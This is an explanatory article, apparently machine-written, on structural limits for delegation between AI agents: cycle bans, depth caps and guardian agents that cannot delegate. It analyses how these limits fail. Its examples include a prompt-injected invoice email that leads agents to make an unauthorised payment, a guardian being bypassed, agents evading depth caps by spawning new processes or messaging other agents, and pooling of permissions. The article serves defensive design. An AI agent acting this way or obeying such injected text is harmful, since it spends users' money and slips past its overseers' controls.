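# Limits on delegation between AI agents: acyclic graphs, depth limits and guardian agents that cannot delegate

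## Delegation, authority and privilege escalation among AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. When several agents work together, one usually splits a task and passes the pieces to the others. Permissions, such as those to read a mailbox, change a file or move money, tend to be passed along with the work. Security specialists have long worried that someone at the far end of such a chain could end up able to do something nobody meant to allow. One response is to limit the shape of the chain by forbidding agents to pass work in a circle, capping the number of steps, or barring the agents that check others from delegating. Whether such limits keep agents from gaining unintended powers depends largely on what counts as a gain and which chain the designer has in mind.

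### Agents that use tools

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it treats some of that text as commands. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation security, describes a loop in which the model emits a structured tool call that names an operation, such as reading a file or transferring funds, and supplies its parameters. An execution layer passes the call to a local function or an outside service. The result then goes into the model's context, the text from which it generates its next step, and the loop repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has such a loop.

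Nobody writes down the sequence of tool calls in advance. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the choice of action at step t as a random draw:

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is stored memory. Everything to the right of the bar conditions the same sample, including both the user's request and any text from a web page or an email.

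Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, putting instructions into content that the agent will read and follow. Siu and colleagues point out that an instruction in outside content is not necessarily an attack, since a cooking assistant should follow the oven temperature in a stranger's recipe. They count a case as indirect prompt injection (the kind that arrives through outside content) only when the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Judging whether an action serves that objective is difficult. They define this test as an oracle, a function that an ideal judge would compute, and real defences only approximate it.

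An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or gives work to, and it may delegate further. Authority is the set of operations an agent is permitted to perform on resources. Delegation means that one agent gives another a task. The authority to carry out the task may or may not come with it, which causes many of the problems with delegation.

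Splitting work between agents can improve security. An article published by O'Reilly, whose writer is developing a protocol for this problem, gives a simple example in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it, and only the banking agent needs the power to move money. The literature on delegation limits is somewhat ahead of practice, however. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also had a router agent that hands a query to a specialist.

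### Four graphs that look alike

A delegation graph shows each agent as a point, with an arrow from each delegating agent to the agent it delegates to. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, also includes users and services as points. It attaches to every request the path of delegations that supports it, written π = (v₀, v₁, …, v_k), where v_k is the agent making the request. The path matters because an agent can receive work from more than one other agent. If a sales agent and a payroll agent both delegate to the same assistant, the assistant must base each request on one delegation path and may not combine the permissions from both.

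A role graph is written before any run begins. Its points are kinds of agent, and its arrows show which kinds may delegate to which. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions while they run, allows a delegation only if a rule names both the delegating agent's type and the receiving agent's type. The rule also sets a maximum depth.

A spawn tree, by contrast, records which agent instance started which during a single run. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, the surrounding software starts a child agent only at its parent's request, so each child has one parent and the record forms a tree. The record cannot contain a cycle, because no instance can start an ancestor that was already running.

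The graph of which roles may call which can contain a cycle even though the tree of spawned agents does not. If planners may call coders and coders may call planners, a run could produce planner 1, coder 1, planner 2, coder 2 and so on without end, and the spawn tree would still be a straight line. *VERA* (2026), a system for withdrawing delegated authority, uses the same fact deliberately. It represents retries and looping orchestrator code as successive events, which keeps every signed record of a run acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from an agent back to itself. (Its records are not trees, since one agent can take authority from two delegators.) The claim that a multi-agent system "is acyclic" therefore means little until one knows which graph it describes.

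Messages and data travel along yet other paths. Reid and colleagues define a link between two agents as any channel through which one affects the other, including a shared file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the graph of who passed authority to whom from the graph of where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox belongs to both graphs, because an agent needs permission to read it and it is a source of text that strangers wrote. Some defences monitor only the flows. For example, SEAgent, presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), blocks calls when the information flows between agents and tools match a forbidden pattern.

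The flow graph is rarely acyclic, because a subagent normally reports back, and even one delegation and its reply create a loop. Two subagents with no arrow between them in the delegation graph can still influence each other through a folder that both can write to.

### Three forms of privilege escalation

Privilege escalation is an action that exceeds either the authority the user's task required or the authority the user could grant. If a user asks for a summary of a mailbox and the agent deletes a message, the agent has exceeded the task, even though the user could have ordered the deletion. If the agent shows a junior employee everyone's salary, it has exceeded the authority that employee could grant.

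This usage is broader than that of Surapani and colleagues, who list privilege escalation, confused deputies and prompt injection as separate threats and use "privilege escalation" only for authority that expands as it passes down the chain. The broader sense suits the question of delegation limits better, because a limit could completely stop authority from expanding and the user's money could still end up in the wrong account.

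#### Authority amplification

*DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling what delegated agents do, uses the term "authority amplification" for cases where a delegate receives more authority than its delegator had. For example, an orchestrator that may only read a ledger starts a subagent that may also write to it. The opposing rule, attenuation, requires that a delegate's authority never exceed its delegator's. Software can enforce this rule by comparing two sets of permissions.

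The definition of amplification is narrow and does not cover all excess access. In a banking example from the O'Reilly article, a planning agent reads liquidity projections and assigns one agent to draw charts and another to review the wording. Unless permissions shrink at the handover, both agents may have more access than their work requires. This is not amplification, because neither has more access than the planning agent had.

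#### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. According to Surapani and colleagues, the program holds several authorities at once and cannot determine which one applies to a given request.

Siu and colleagues supply a formal condition. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) such that x has permission to access y. When an agent's action accesses some target on behalf of a logged-in user, the agent is a confused deputy if

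(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries. The agent has access because it performs administrative tasks there. If it runs the query, it uses its own permissions when it should have used the employee's. This happens without any transfer of permissions, and every entry in R may be exactly what the administrator intended.

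According to Surapani and colleagues, language models change the problem in several ways. They choose actions probabilistically, depending on the text in front of them. Authority is spread over people, operators and several agents. A hostile request can also arrive inside a document, without an explicit call to the program. In that case, the party without authority may be the document's author rather than the logged-in user, and the formal condition extends naturally by replacing the user with the author: (author, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

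#### Instruction-level escalation

Privilege can escalate when untrusted text reaches an agent as though it were an instruction from a more trusted source. The simplest case is prompt injection against a single agent. A less obvious case arises with delegation, when an orchestrator reads a hostile message and repeats its demand in a task it assigns to a subagent. The subagent receives a correctly authenticated task from its own orchestrator, so the demand now carries the orchestrator's authority, although nobody's permissions have changed.

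Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. Many attacks are both. But the salary request contains no disguised text, so a perfect filter for injected instructions would let it through. It therefore seems worth keeping the two terms separate.

### The limits as conditions on a graph

Let G be a delegation graph whose first agent is r, let d be a whole number, and let C be the set of guardian agents, which are agents whose job is to check, approve or block what other agents propose. The limits are then:

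1. **No cycles.** G contains no path v₁ → v₂ → … → v_k → v₁, and no arrow from an agent to itself.
2. **Maximum depth.** No path that starts at r has more than d arrows. The first agent is at depth 0, the agents it delegates to are at depth 1, and so on.
3. **Terminal guardians.** For every guardian g in C, G contains no arrow g → v. An agent that may receive work but may not delegate any is a terminal agent.

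The depth limit is ambiguous unless the designer specifies whether a path may visit the same agent more than once. If it may, any cycle reachable from r produces arbitrarily long paths, so the depth limit already excludes such cycles. If it may not, a graph of three agents can satisfy d = 2 and still contain a cycle. The designer also has to specify whether G is the role graph or the record of a run.

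Defenders of the ban on cycles mostly expect it to ensure that delegation ends. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context, describes the endless chain they fear, in which an agent passes its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, that subagent does the same, and no agent does any work. Each agent in this chain is a new instance, so the cycle exists only in the role graph. Defenders may also hope that the ban keeps responsibility traceable, since it stops an agent from passing a request through other agents and getting it back looking like someone else's.

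A depth limit is meant to keep delegation chains short. *Bounded Agents* treats each agent in a chain as an attack surface, and on that view a chain with fewer steps between the user and the action gives an attacker fewer places to get in and the user's intention fewer places to get lost. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising agents, defines depth-bounded delegation as delegation that may extend up to a fixed length K, but makes the bound optional.

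The argument for terminal guardians, which cannot delegate, is that delegation would give attackers a way around the guardian's check. An attacker who fooled a guardian might get it to start a new agent with the guardian's authority, or to pass the decision to an agent the attacker already controls. Removing the guardian's outgoing edges from the delegation graph closes both routes. This is simple to implement, since in *L3M* the right to start other agents is a setting with three levels, one of which is "off".

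All of these conditions are about arrows. None mentions the authority that an arrow carries, and none mentions messages.

No published design appears to propose all three limits as a set, and no experiment appears to test them together. Two designs come fairly close:

- *NostrAgent* (2026), an identity system for agents, checks seven conditions at every step of a delegation chain. A depth cap and a ban on cycles are among them, and a guardian is not. Three of the other conditions require the delegate's capabilities, resources and actions to be subsets of the delegator's. The remaining two concern expiry dates and whether each step connects to the next.
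- *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, arranges them in a tree with a human at the root and sets the maximum depth at 5. Every request for review goes to the human, and a parent agent cannot approve what its subagent asks for. A person occupies the guardian's place.

*AESP* also lets an agent delegate only a subset of its own capabilities. Both designs therefore combine attenuation with limits on the shape of the delegation graph, which suggests that their designers did not expect limits on shape to be enough.

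### An invoice in the inbox

A small case shows why they might not. It adapts an example from Surapani and colleagues.

A user has an orchestrator that is allowed to read the user's inbox. A finance agent can look up invoices and pay them, because the user sometimes wants invoices paid. A guardian agent reviews payments and is not allowed to delegate. Today the user asks the orchestrator for a summary of this month's invoices. In one email, a sender outside the company writes that an invoice is overdue and that the money must go to a new account by this evening.

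The orchestrator reads the email and treats the demand as part of its job. It tells the finance agent to settle the overdue invoice, but not that the user asked only for reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with its own valid credential, the service confirms that the caller is the finance agent, and the payment goes through. Surapani and colleagues observe of their version that the service can authenticate the caller but cannot determine that text in an email led the system to exceed what the user had delegated.

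The delegation graph for this run has at most two arrows, one from the orchestrator to the finance agent and one from the orchestrator to the guardian. It has no cycles, and its depth of 1 satisfies the strictest depth limit that still permits any delegation. The guardian has no outgoing arrow, so the run satisfies all three limits even though the payment is unauthorised.

The guardian may have been bypassed, since the rule about terminal guardians restricts what a guardian does but does not require anyone to consult it. Surapani and colleagues note that a check placed next to the model fails if tool calls take a route that bypasses it. A guardian's position can also leave it unable to block messages. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) contrasts a gateway, through which all messages must pass, with a continuous listener, which receives the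 traffic but cannot block a message before delivery. A listener can alert a coordinating agent to act, but that may be too late to stop a bank transfer.

Even if every payment has to pass the guardian, the guardian's inability to delegate does not help it recognize this attack. It sees a proposal from the finance agent to pay an overdue invoice at the orchestrator's request, which accurately describes what the two agents did. If the guardian sees neither the user's original request nor the email, it cannot distinguish this payment from one the user ordered. If it does see the email and is itself a language model, it is reading the attacker's text, which might claim that the user has already approved the transfer.

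The case is a confused deputy in the extended sense. The finance agent used its authority for the sender of the email, who is not entitled to pay invoices, though the user may well be. It is also instruction-level escalation, since a stranger's demand reached the finance agent as a task from the orchestrator. Whether it involves amplification depends on how the system assigns authority. If the finance agent holds its payment right directly from the company, the orchestrator gave it no authority, so none was amplified. If the system works out authority afresh for each request, along the path from user to orchestrator to finance agent, then the payment exceeded the permission to read that was passed along that path. In that second case, a reference monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model that checks every protected action before it runs, could refuse the payment if it had a record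 of the authority passed at each step.

Setting d to 0 would block this payment because the orchestrator could no longer delegate to the finance agent, but it would also prevent all other delegation. The company would still have invoices to pay, so it might well give the payment tool to the orchestrator itself. The same email could then trigger the same payment, with only one agent and no arrows in the delegation graph.

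## What forbidding delegation cycles does and does not prevent

Forbidding cycles among agent instances changes nothing in a system where agents delegate only by starting new subagents, because the delegation graph is then always a tree, and trees have no cycles.

The ban does restrict role graphs, such as the one in which planners and coders may call each other. It also restricts standing agents, which keep running between tasks and take work from several callers. If a sales agent and a billing agent can call each other, the cycle keeps returning to the same two programs, and both hang if each waits for the other's reply. Stored records of who granted which permission to whom can also contain cycles. These records may remain after the task that produced them ends, which matters when someone wants to revoke a permission.

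### How software finds a cycle

Before a run, software can check the role graph for cycles with a depth-first search. The search follows arrows from role to role and keeps a list of the roles on its current path. If an arrow leads to a role already on the list, the graph contains a cycle. When a role has no unexplored arrows left, the search marks it as finished, removes it from the list and returns to the previous role. It examines each role and each arrow once, so the work grows in proportion to their total number.

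*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to the source code of agent programs. Its tool looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of points that can all reach one another, and keeps any group that has more than one point or a point with an arrow to itself. If the agent that a call will reach cannot be identified from the code, the tool records the target as unresolved. Any search made before the run has the same gap, because an agent that picks its delegates from a directory during the run adds arrows after the search is finished.

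A run-time test can cover those arrows. Before agent u delegates to agent v, the software compares v with u and each of u's ancestors, and refuses the delegation if it finds a match. An agent at depth k has k ancestors, so the test needs at most k + 1 comparisons.

The cycle test gives different results depending on whether it compares instance identifiers or roles. If it compares identifiers, it never rejects a delegation in a spawn tree, because each new agent has a new identifier. A test that compares roles rejects the second planner in a chain, even if that planner would have done one small job and finished.

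The whole graph can contain a cycle even if every path passes the test. Suppose A starts a task and delegates to B, and on another day B starts a task and delegates to A. Neither path repeats a name, but a record covering both days has a cycle between A and B. This cycle does not prevent either task from ending. A system that stores grants permanently would have to test each new arrow against the entire record and add arrows one at a time, because opposite arrows added at the same moment could both pass.

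The test also needs a truthful list of ancestors. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who has stolen a child agent's signing key. If only the child signs the record of who delegated to it, the attacker can name a false parent to hide the real ancestors. The paper proposes requiring both the parent and the child to sign each delegation. It advises that simpler linked records are adequate within one organisation's trusted system, and that the second signature matters when delegation crosses between organisations.

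A service has to compare agents' names to detect a cycle, because a delegation chain can return to an earlier agent while its steps stay in chronological order. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, requires the receiving service to check that the steps are in chronological order, that the recipient at each step is the delegator at the next, and that permissions only shrink. A chain from the user to A, then to B, then back to A can pass all of these checks. The service may add its own policy against repeated agents, but the listed rules do not require one.

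### Whether authority grows around a cycle

One worry about cycles is that authority might build up as a task goes round. Let Auth(A) be the set of operations that agent A may perform, and suppose that A delegates to B, B to C, and C back to A. If every arrow obeys attenuation, then

Auth(A) ⊇ Auth(B) ⊇ Auth(C) ⊇ Auth(A).

The chain starts and ends with the same set, so all three sets must be equal, and delegating around the cycle gives no agent anything it did not already have.

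Without attenuation, a single delegation can increase authority even in a graph with no cycles, as when an orchestrator with read-only access to a ledger starts a subagent that can write to it. Forbidding cycles is therefore not sufficient to prevent authority amplification. It is also not necessary, because a cycle doesn't amplify authority if none of its delegations adds any. Checking whether each delegation adds authority is more useful, and it works for a chain of any length.

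The equality has an awkward consequence. If attenuation applied to everything an agent may ever do, all the agents on a cycle would need identical permissions, and there would be little point in having a planner and a coder. *Agent-ZTA* avoids this by working out authority separately for each request. If C(u, v) is the set of operations that u passes to v, then an agent at the end of the path v₀ → v₁ → … → v_k may do at most

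C(v₀, v₁) ∩ C(v₁, v₂) ∩ … ∩ C(v_{k−1}, v_k).

When work comes back to A through B and C, the longer path adds terms to the intersection that determines A's authority for that request. That authority may shrink, but it cannot grow, even if A has broad powers in other tasks.

A subagent with read-only access could ask its orchestrator, which can also make payments, to make one. If the orchestrator uses its full permissions to carry out the request, it becomes a confused deputy. A ban on cycles blocks this request because the orchestrator is the subagent's ancestor. But the subagent can still ask a finance agent that is not its ancestor, and the same payment goes through. The problem arises when an agent with few permissions directs one with more that does not check on whose behalf it is acting, whether or not there is a cycle.

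### Termination

The ban does more to make delegation stop. In a role graph with n roles and no cycles, a chain can use each role at most once, so it has at most n − 1 arrows. The endless chain of identical subagents that *LCM* describes needs a role with an arrow to itself, and the ban removes that arrow. (*LCM*'s own remedy keeps the arrow and requires a subagent that delegates further to state what work it will keep.)

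Limiting the length of delegation chains does not limit the amount of work, however. An orchestrator can call a subagent, reject its answer and call it again indefinitely, and the delegation graph will still contain only one arrow. *Agent Mesh* (2026), a paper on making delegation reliable, reports a loop of 54 calls that ended only because a human noticed it. Every call had succeeded, so no error set off an alarm. In the paper's runs, delegation most often failed because the agent kept taking successful actions that no longer changed the outcome.

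Hou and colleagues give some idea of how much of the problem lies outside delegation. They scanned 6,549 public repositories of agent software for paths that could repeat model calls or other costly steps without an effective limit. Their tool reported 74 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, spread over 47 projects. The reviewers confirmed that the code could loop, not that it had done so in use, and the scan may have missed cases. The confirmed failures fell into these groups:

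| Pattern | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejection | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Chat between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflow loops | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 |
| Feedback through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 |

The top two groups account for nearly half of the failures, and neither pattern needs a second agent. A ban on delegation cycles could not have caught a program that repeatedly prompts one model for a valid plan. In all 68 failures, the repeated path lacked a strong bound, such as a maximum number of turns or a time limit. Hou and colleagues do not count an exit that relies on the model to end the loop as a strong bound. They also warn that a cap on an inner agent's turns does not limit an outer loop that keeps calling that agent.

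An attacker can exploit an unbounded loop by sending input that keeps it running. This usually causes a large bill or an unavailable service, which is serious but not privilege escalation.

### Approving one's own request

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests a sensitive action may not also approve it. Suppose a purchasing agent needs approval for a large order and asks an office assistant to obtain it. The assistant forwards the request to whichever agent holds the approver role that day. If that is the purchasing agent, it gets its own request back under the assistant's name and may well approve it. Forbidding delegation cycles prevents the assistant from forwarding the request back to the purchasing agent.

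Forbidding cycles does not stop a purchasing agent from starting two subagents and asking both to approve its request. *Overlaying Governance* includes a form of delegation that is valid only when several parties authorise it, for example any two out of three. If the system let the requester's own subagents be two of those parties, they could meet the requirement with a graph that has two arrows and no cycle. It would work better for the software to reject any approver that is the requester itself or was started by the requester. *AESP* is stricter and leaves every approval to a human.

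### Taking back a right that two parties gave each other

Cycles do the clearest harm when someone withdraws a permission, a problem that database designers worked out in the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the rules for System R, a database then under development at IBM. The user who creates a table owns it and holds every right to it. The owner can grant a right to another user and can add the "grant option", which lets the recipient grant that right to others. If the owner later revokes a grant, the result should be as if the grant had never been made.

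Take the following grants of the right to read a table, all with the grant option. The times are only illustrative.

- At time 5, the owner grants the right to X.
- At time 10, X grants it to Y.
- At time 15, Y grants it back to X.
- At time 20, X grants it to Z.

The owner now revokes the grant to X. Under one obvious rule, people keep a right as long as they still hold a grant of it from somebody. X still holds one from Y, so X, Y and Z all keep the right. But none of them has the owner's permission any longer, because X and Y now have the right only from each other.

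One correct method traces every grant back to the owner and cancels any that no longer connect. Griffiths and Wade use the timestamps instead. After a revocation, the database finds the earliest grant that the affected user still holds with the grant option. It then cancels every grant of that right that the user made before that time, and repeats the procedure for each recipient of a cancelled grant. If the user no longer holds the right with the grant option, the database cancels every grant of that right the user made.

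In the example, the earliest remaining grant to X dates from time 15. X's grant to Y dates from time 10, before X had any surviving source, so the database cancels it. X's grant to Z, made at time 20, remains for now. Y holds nothing after the first cancellation, so the database cancels Y's grant to X. X then holds nothing either, so the database also cancels X's grant to Z.

The method works because a grant only counts as support for later grants. Tracing the support for a right backwards leads to an earlier grant at every step, so the trail can never loop. There are finitely many grants, so it must end at the owner. System R allowed users to grant rights in a circle but made sure that the circle could not support itself.

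The original version had a mistake. If X granted Y the same right twice, the database kept only the earlier timestamp. Suppose X receives the right from the owner at time 10 and grants it to Y at time 20. X then receives it from an independent source at time 30 and grants it to Y again at time 40. If the owner revokes the grant made at time 10, the database compares Y's recorded grant at time 20 with X's remaining source at time 30 and takes the right away from Y, although the grant at time 40 had a valid source. Database researchers corrected this in 1978 by allowing several grants between the same two users. The mistake wrongly denied access, but it did not let anyone keep a right they should have lost.

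A right can outlast its source even in a graph with no cycles. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe granting and revoking as essentially unchanged in later database systems, but *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) proposed one addition, a form of revocation that does not cascade to later grants. An administrator who chooses it deliberately leaves those grants in place.

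Many designs for agents solve the circular case in another way. They represent permissions as signed records called tokens. Each delegated token descends from exactly one earlier token, so the tokens form a tree even when the agents delegate in a cycle. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), revoking an agent's token invalidates every token that descends from it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a set of security protocols for agents run by different organisations, has the same rule. If X passes a token to Y and Y passes one back, the token X receives descends from X's original token and becomes invalid with it.

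Circular grants are therefore dangerous mainly in systems that record who gave a right to whom but not which earlier grant each later one relied on, and that check only whether some grant remains. The effect of a revocation also depends on when the system checks for it. System R checked a user's right to a table once per transaction, so a revocation had no effect on a transaction that had already passed the check. *AgentCap* checks every step from the token in use back to the root for revocation each time it verifies a chain, and never relies on an earlier result.

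### Cycles that nobody can construct

Some systems make a cycle of grants infeasible to create, so they don't need to search for one. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a scheme, built from signed statements, for checking permissions without a network connection. An agent delegates by issuing a "vouch", a statement that endorses an earlier statement and limits what the endorsement covers. The vouch contains a cryptographic hash of the statement it endorses, a short value that changes if anyone alters that statement.

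Two Vouchsafe statements cannot, in practice, endorse each other. Each would have to contain the other's hash, which can be computed only once the other statement is complete, so each would have to be finished before the other. The only way around this would be to choose a hash in advance and then construct a statement that produces it, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that with the hash function Vouchsafe uses. Like the timestamp in System R, the hash forces every reference to point backwards in time, but it does not require a trusted clock.

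*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for government systems with several agents, links its tokens in the opposite direction, so that each delegated token contains the hash of its parent. This also rules out cycles, because a parent token must be created before its child. A guarantee built into the structure of the data still holds when a policy is badly configured, and *InterSAGE* adopts this as a design principle.

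But the guarantee covers only statements, not the agents that issue them. Agent P can issue a statement, agent Q can endorse it, and P can then endorse Q's endorsement. The three statements form a chain with no cycle, even though P and Q have endorsed each other. This causes no harm in Kuri's model because a chain of endorsements counts only if it starts with someone the verifier already trusts, and its authority is the intersection of all the limits along it. If the verifier trusts neither P nor Q, they gain no authority by endorsing each other, no matter how many times they do it.

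Revocation is a weak point of this scheme. A verifier with no network connection can rely only on the statements it holds, and an agent presenting its own endorsements has no reason to include a notice that cancels one of them. Verifiers can store these notices themselves, and Kuri suggests expiry dates so that old permissions lapse without one. But a verifier that has not received a revocation notice will accept the revoked permission.

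### An agent with two parents

Even a perfectly enforced ban on cycles leaves a simple way to escalate privileges. For example, an orchestrator that may read customer files and send email might give one subagent only the right to read and another only the right to send, so that neither can email a customer's file to a stranger. If both subagents then delegate work to the same assistant and each passes on its right, the assistant can both read the file and email it.

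The graph has four arrows, no cycle and a depth of 2, and no arrow adds authority. But if the software combines the authority the assistant has received, the assistant can both read and send, and the orchestrator's precaution fails. The assistant then has more authority than either of the agents that delegated to it, and more than either task required.

System R pooled permissions in this way, giving a user all the rights to a table that anyone had granted them. This makes sense for a person who uses the rights at their own discretion. An assistant working for two callers is in a different position, because each caller's permission was meant for that caller's task. Griffiths and Wade recognized part of this problem and proposed labelled grants, which tie a right passed onward to one source. If that source withdrew the labelled grant, the onward grant with the same label would also be revoked,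 even if the person in the middle still had the right from another source.

*Agent-ZTA*'s rule of one path per request prevents this pooling. The assistant may only read on the path through the reader and only send on the path through the mailer, so an operation that required both, such as forwarding a stored file, would fail on either path. The path comes from trusted delegation records, so the assistant cannot invent one. Kuri also requires a single path to support everything a request needs.

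This stops the assistant from pooling permissions within one request, but not from using them one after the other. The assistant could read the file in a request that rests on the reader's path, then send its contents in a request that rests on the mailer's path. Both requests are valid. The assistant carries the file's contents between them in its context, which neither permission check examines. *Agent-ZTA* relies on an outside monitor to detect security problems, and can restrict one branch of the work after the monitor reports one. It supports its rules with formal arguments and worked examples but no experiment. A simpler remedy is to start a separate assistant for each caller, with no shared memory or files, which turns the graph back into a tree and keeps the text from one task out of the other.

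### Work that has to come back

Plenty of legitimate work goes back and forth, as when an editor returns a draft for revision or a programmer asks what a vague requirement means. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of specialised agents doing office work, found that delegations often failed because the request lacked information the receiving agent needed. If the recipient could never ask for the missing information, it would have to guess or give up.

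A ban on delegation cycles need not stop a subagent from telling its caller that information is missing, because returning a result is different from delegating back. When a subagent returns a result, its task ends or pauses, and the caller receives text but no new task or authority. For example, the subagent can return "the order number is missing", and the caller can then look up the number and call it again. When a subagent delegates back, it gives its caller a new task and may have to wait for the caller to finish it.

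Revision can follow the same pattern. The orchestrator asks a writer for a draft, passes the draft to a reviewer, gets the comments and calls the writer again. The delegation graph has one arrow to the writer and one to the reviewer, however many rounds they go through. The orchestrator needs a separate limit on the number of rounds, because the ban on cycles doesn't limit them.

The distinction between returning a result and delegating a task depends on the software that enforces it. A subagent can return the text "to finish, I need you to export the customer list and send it to this address". This counts as a result, but if the orchestrator follows it as an instruction, the effect is the same as if the subagent had delegated the export. The orchestrator would act with its own authority, which is probably greater than the subagent's, and the delegation graph would still have no cycle.

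## Depth limits and what they bound

An agent that can start fresh copies of itself can build a chain of any length without creating a cycle among agent instances. A depth limit caps the chain's length. Ordinary software can enforce a limit of d, so that no agent runs at depth d + 1, whatever the model decides or has read. But the limit bounds only the length of chains, and a designer may care more about how many agents run, what they cost, or what the last agent in a chain can do.

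### Counting and enforcing depth

The software that runs the agents stores a number for each one. The first agent has 0, and each new agent gets its parent's number plus one. The software refuses to start a child if the parent's number equals d. Counting down from d to 0 works just as well.

The model must not control the agent's depth count. A prompt could tell an agent that it is at depth 3 and may not delegate, but the model might overlook the instruction, or injected text might contradict it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) similarly distinguishes project-file instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, which software enforces.

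Software can enforce the depth limit by removing an agent's delegation tool or by rejecting calls to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent at the limit normally has no delegation tool, so it does the work itself and returns a summary. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits its parent's whole conversation and exact set of tools. A fork at the limit still has the delegation tool, but calling it returns an error.

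A correct counter can still miss some delegation. An agent with command-line access might start a new copy of the program, whose first agent would be back at depth 0. An agent at the limit might also ask another agent to delegate on its behalf. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to the main conversation and to any other named agent. If the recipient is higher in the tree and acts on the message, it can start the agent that the sender could not. The new agent is the recipient's child, so the spawn tree stays within the limit even though an agent at the limit made the request.

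When delegation crosses between organisations, the receiving service can measure depth by counting the signed steps in the delegation chain. It shouldn't trust a depth that the caller reports.

### How many agents fit under a limit

Suppose each agent starts at most b children during its whole life. There is one agent at depth 0, and there are at most b at depth 1, b² at depth 2 and so on. For b > 1, the total is at most

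N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

Multiplying the sum by b and subtracting the original sum cancels everything except b^(d+1) − 1, which gives the formula. If b = 1, the tree is a single chain of d + 1 agents.

| Children per agent | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 20 | 21 | 8,421 | 3,368,421 |

If each agent can start five children, raising the depth limit from 3 to 5 allows 25 times as many agents. But a depth limit alone does not bound the total, because an agent at depth 0 could start a million children at depth 1.

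The formula also requires b to cover all the children an agent ever starts. A cap on *active* children is weaker, because an orchestrator with a cap of five can start five subagents, wait for them to finish, start five more, and repeat this without limit. A cap on concurrency similarly limits the load at any moment but not the total work.

To limit the total, the system needs a cap on the number of agents started, on running time or on spending. A spending cap is probably the most useful, because it also stops a single agent that keeps retrying, which no limit on the tree can do. All the agents have to share one budget. If the software copies a $10 budget to each of 156 agents, they can spend $1,560 in total.

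### Current settings

These were the default limits in two agent products in late 2026. The figures for OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, come from its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Default maximum depth | 3 | 5 |
| Changing it | An environment variable; 1 turns nesting off | A setting from 1 to 5 |
| At the limit | No delegation tool, or one that returns an error | A "leaf" role without the tools for starting agents |
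| Agents at once | 20 running subagents per session | 5 active children per agent, and 8 running children per spawning session |

OpenClaw applies its limit on children separately to each nested orchestrator, so its defaults permit up to 3,906 active agents, including the main one. Claude Code's cap of 20 covers the whole session and would still apply if a user raised the depth limit to five.

The cap of 20 has exceptions. Resuming a finished subagent takes a slot without checking the limit, and a high-effort mode called ultracode is exempt. Agents in a scripted workflow or an agent team follow separate limits, and Soldani puts the maximum at a thousand copies of Claude Code in a single run. Anthropic does not limit the total number of subagents in a session.

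Both products let an administrator stop delegation earlier. In Claude Code, a subagent can't delegate at any depth if its definition leaves out the delegation tool. Restricting which agents a subagent may start is harder. Claude Code applies a list of permitted types to an agent that runs the main conversation, but ignores the list in a subagent's definition. A designer therefore can't use the list to make a reviewer subagent start only verifiers.

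*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that also has a default depth of 3. The runtime limits each specialist agent's turns too, from 5 for the planner to 10 for the coder. Brady ran one instance for 23 days but did not compare different depths. None of the three sources reports an experiment that favours 3 over 5, so the numbers look like engineering guesses. They may also change soon, since Soldani warns that Claude Code's limits and interfaces change weekly.

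### The dispute over numeric limits

In the 1990s, designers of certificate systems debated how to control delegation. Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI) is a scheme in which a signed certificate gives the holder of a cryptographic key permission to do something. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) records that the SPKI working group split into three camps. Some members wanted no control over delegation, some wanted a yes/no flag, and some wanted an integer limit on its depth.

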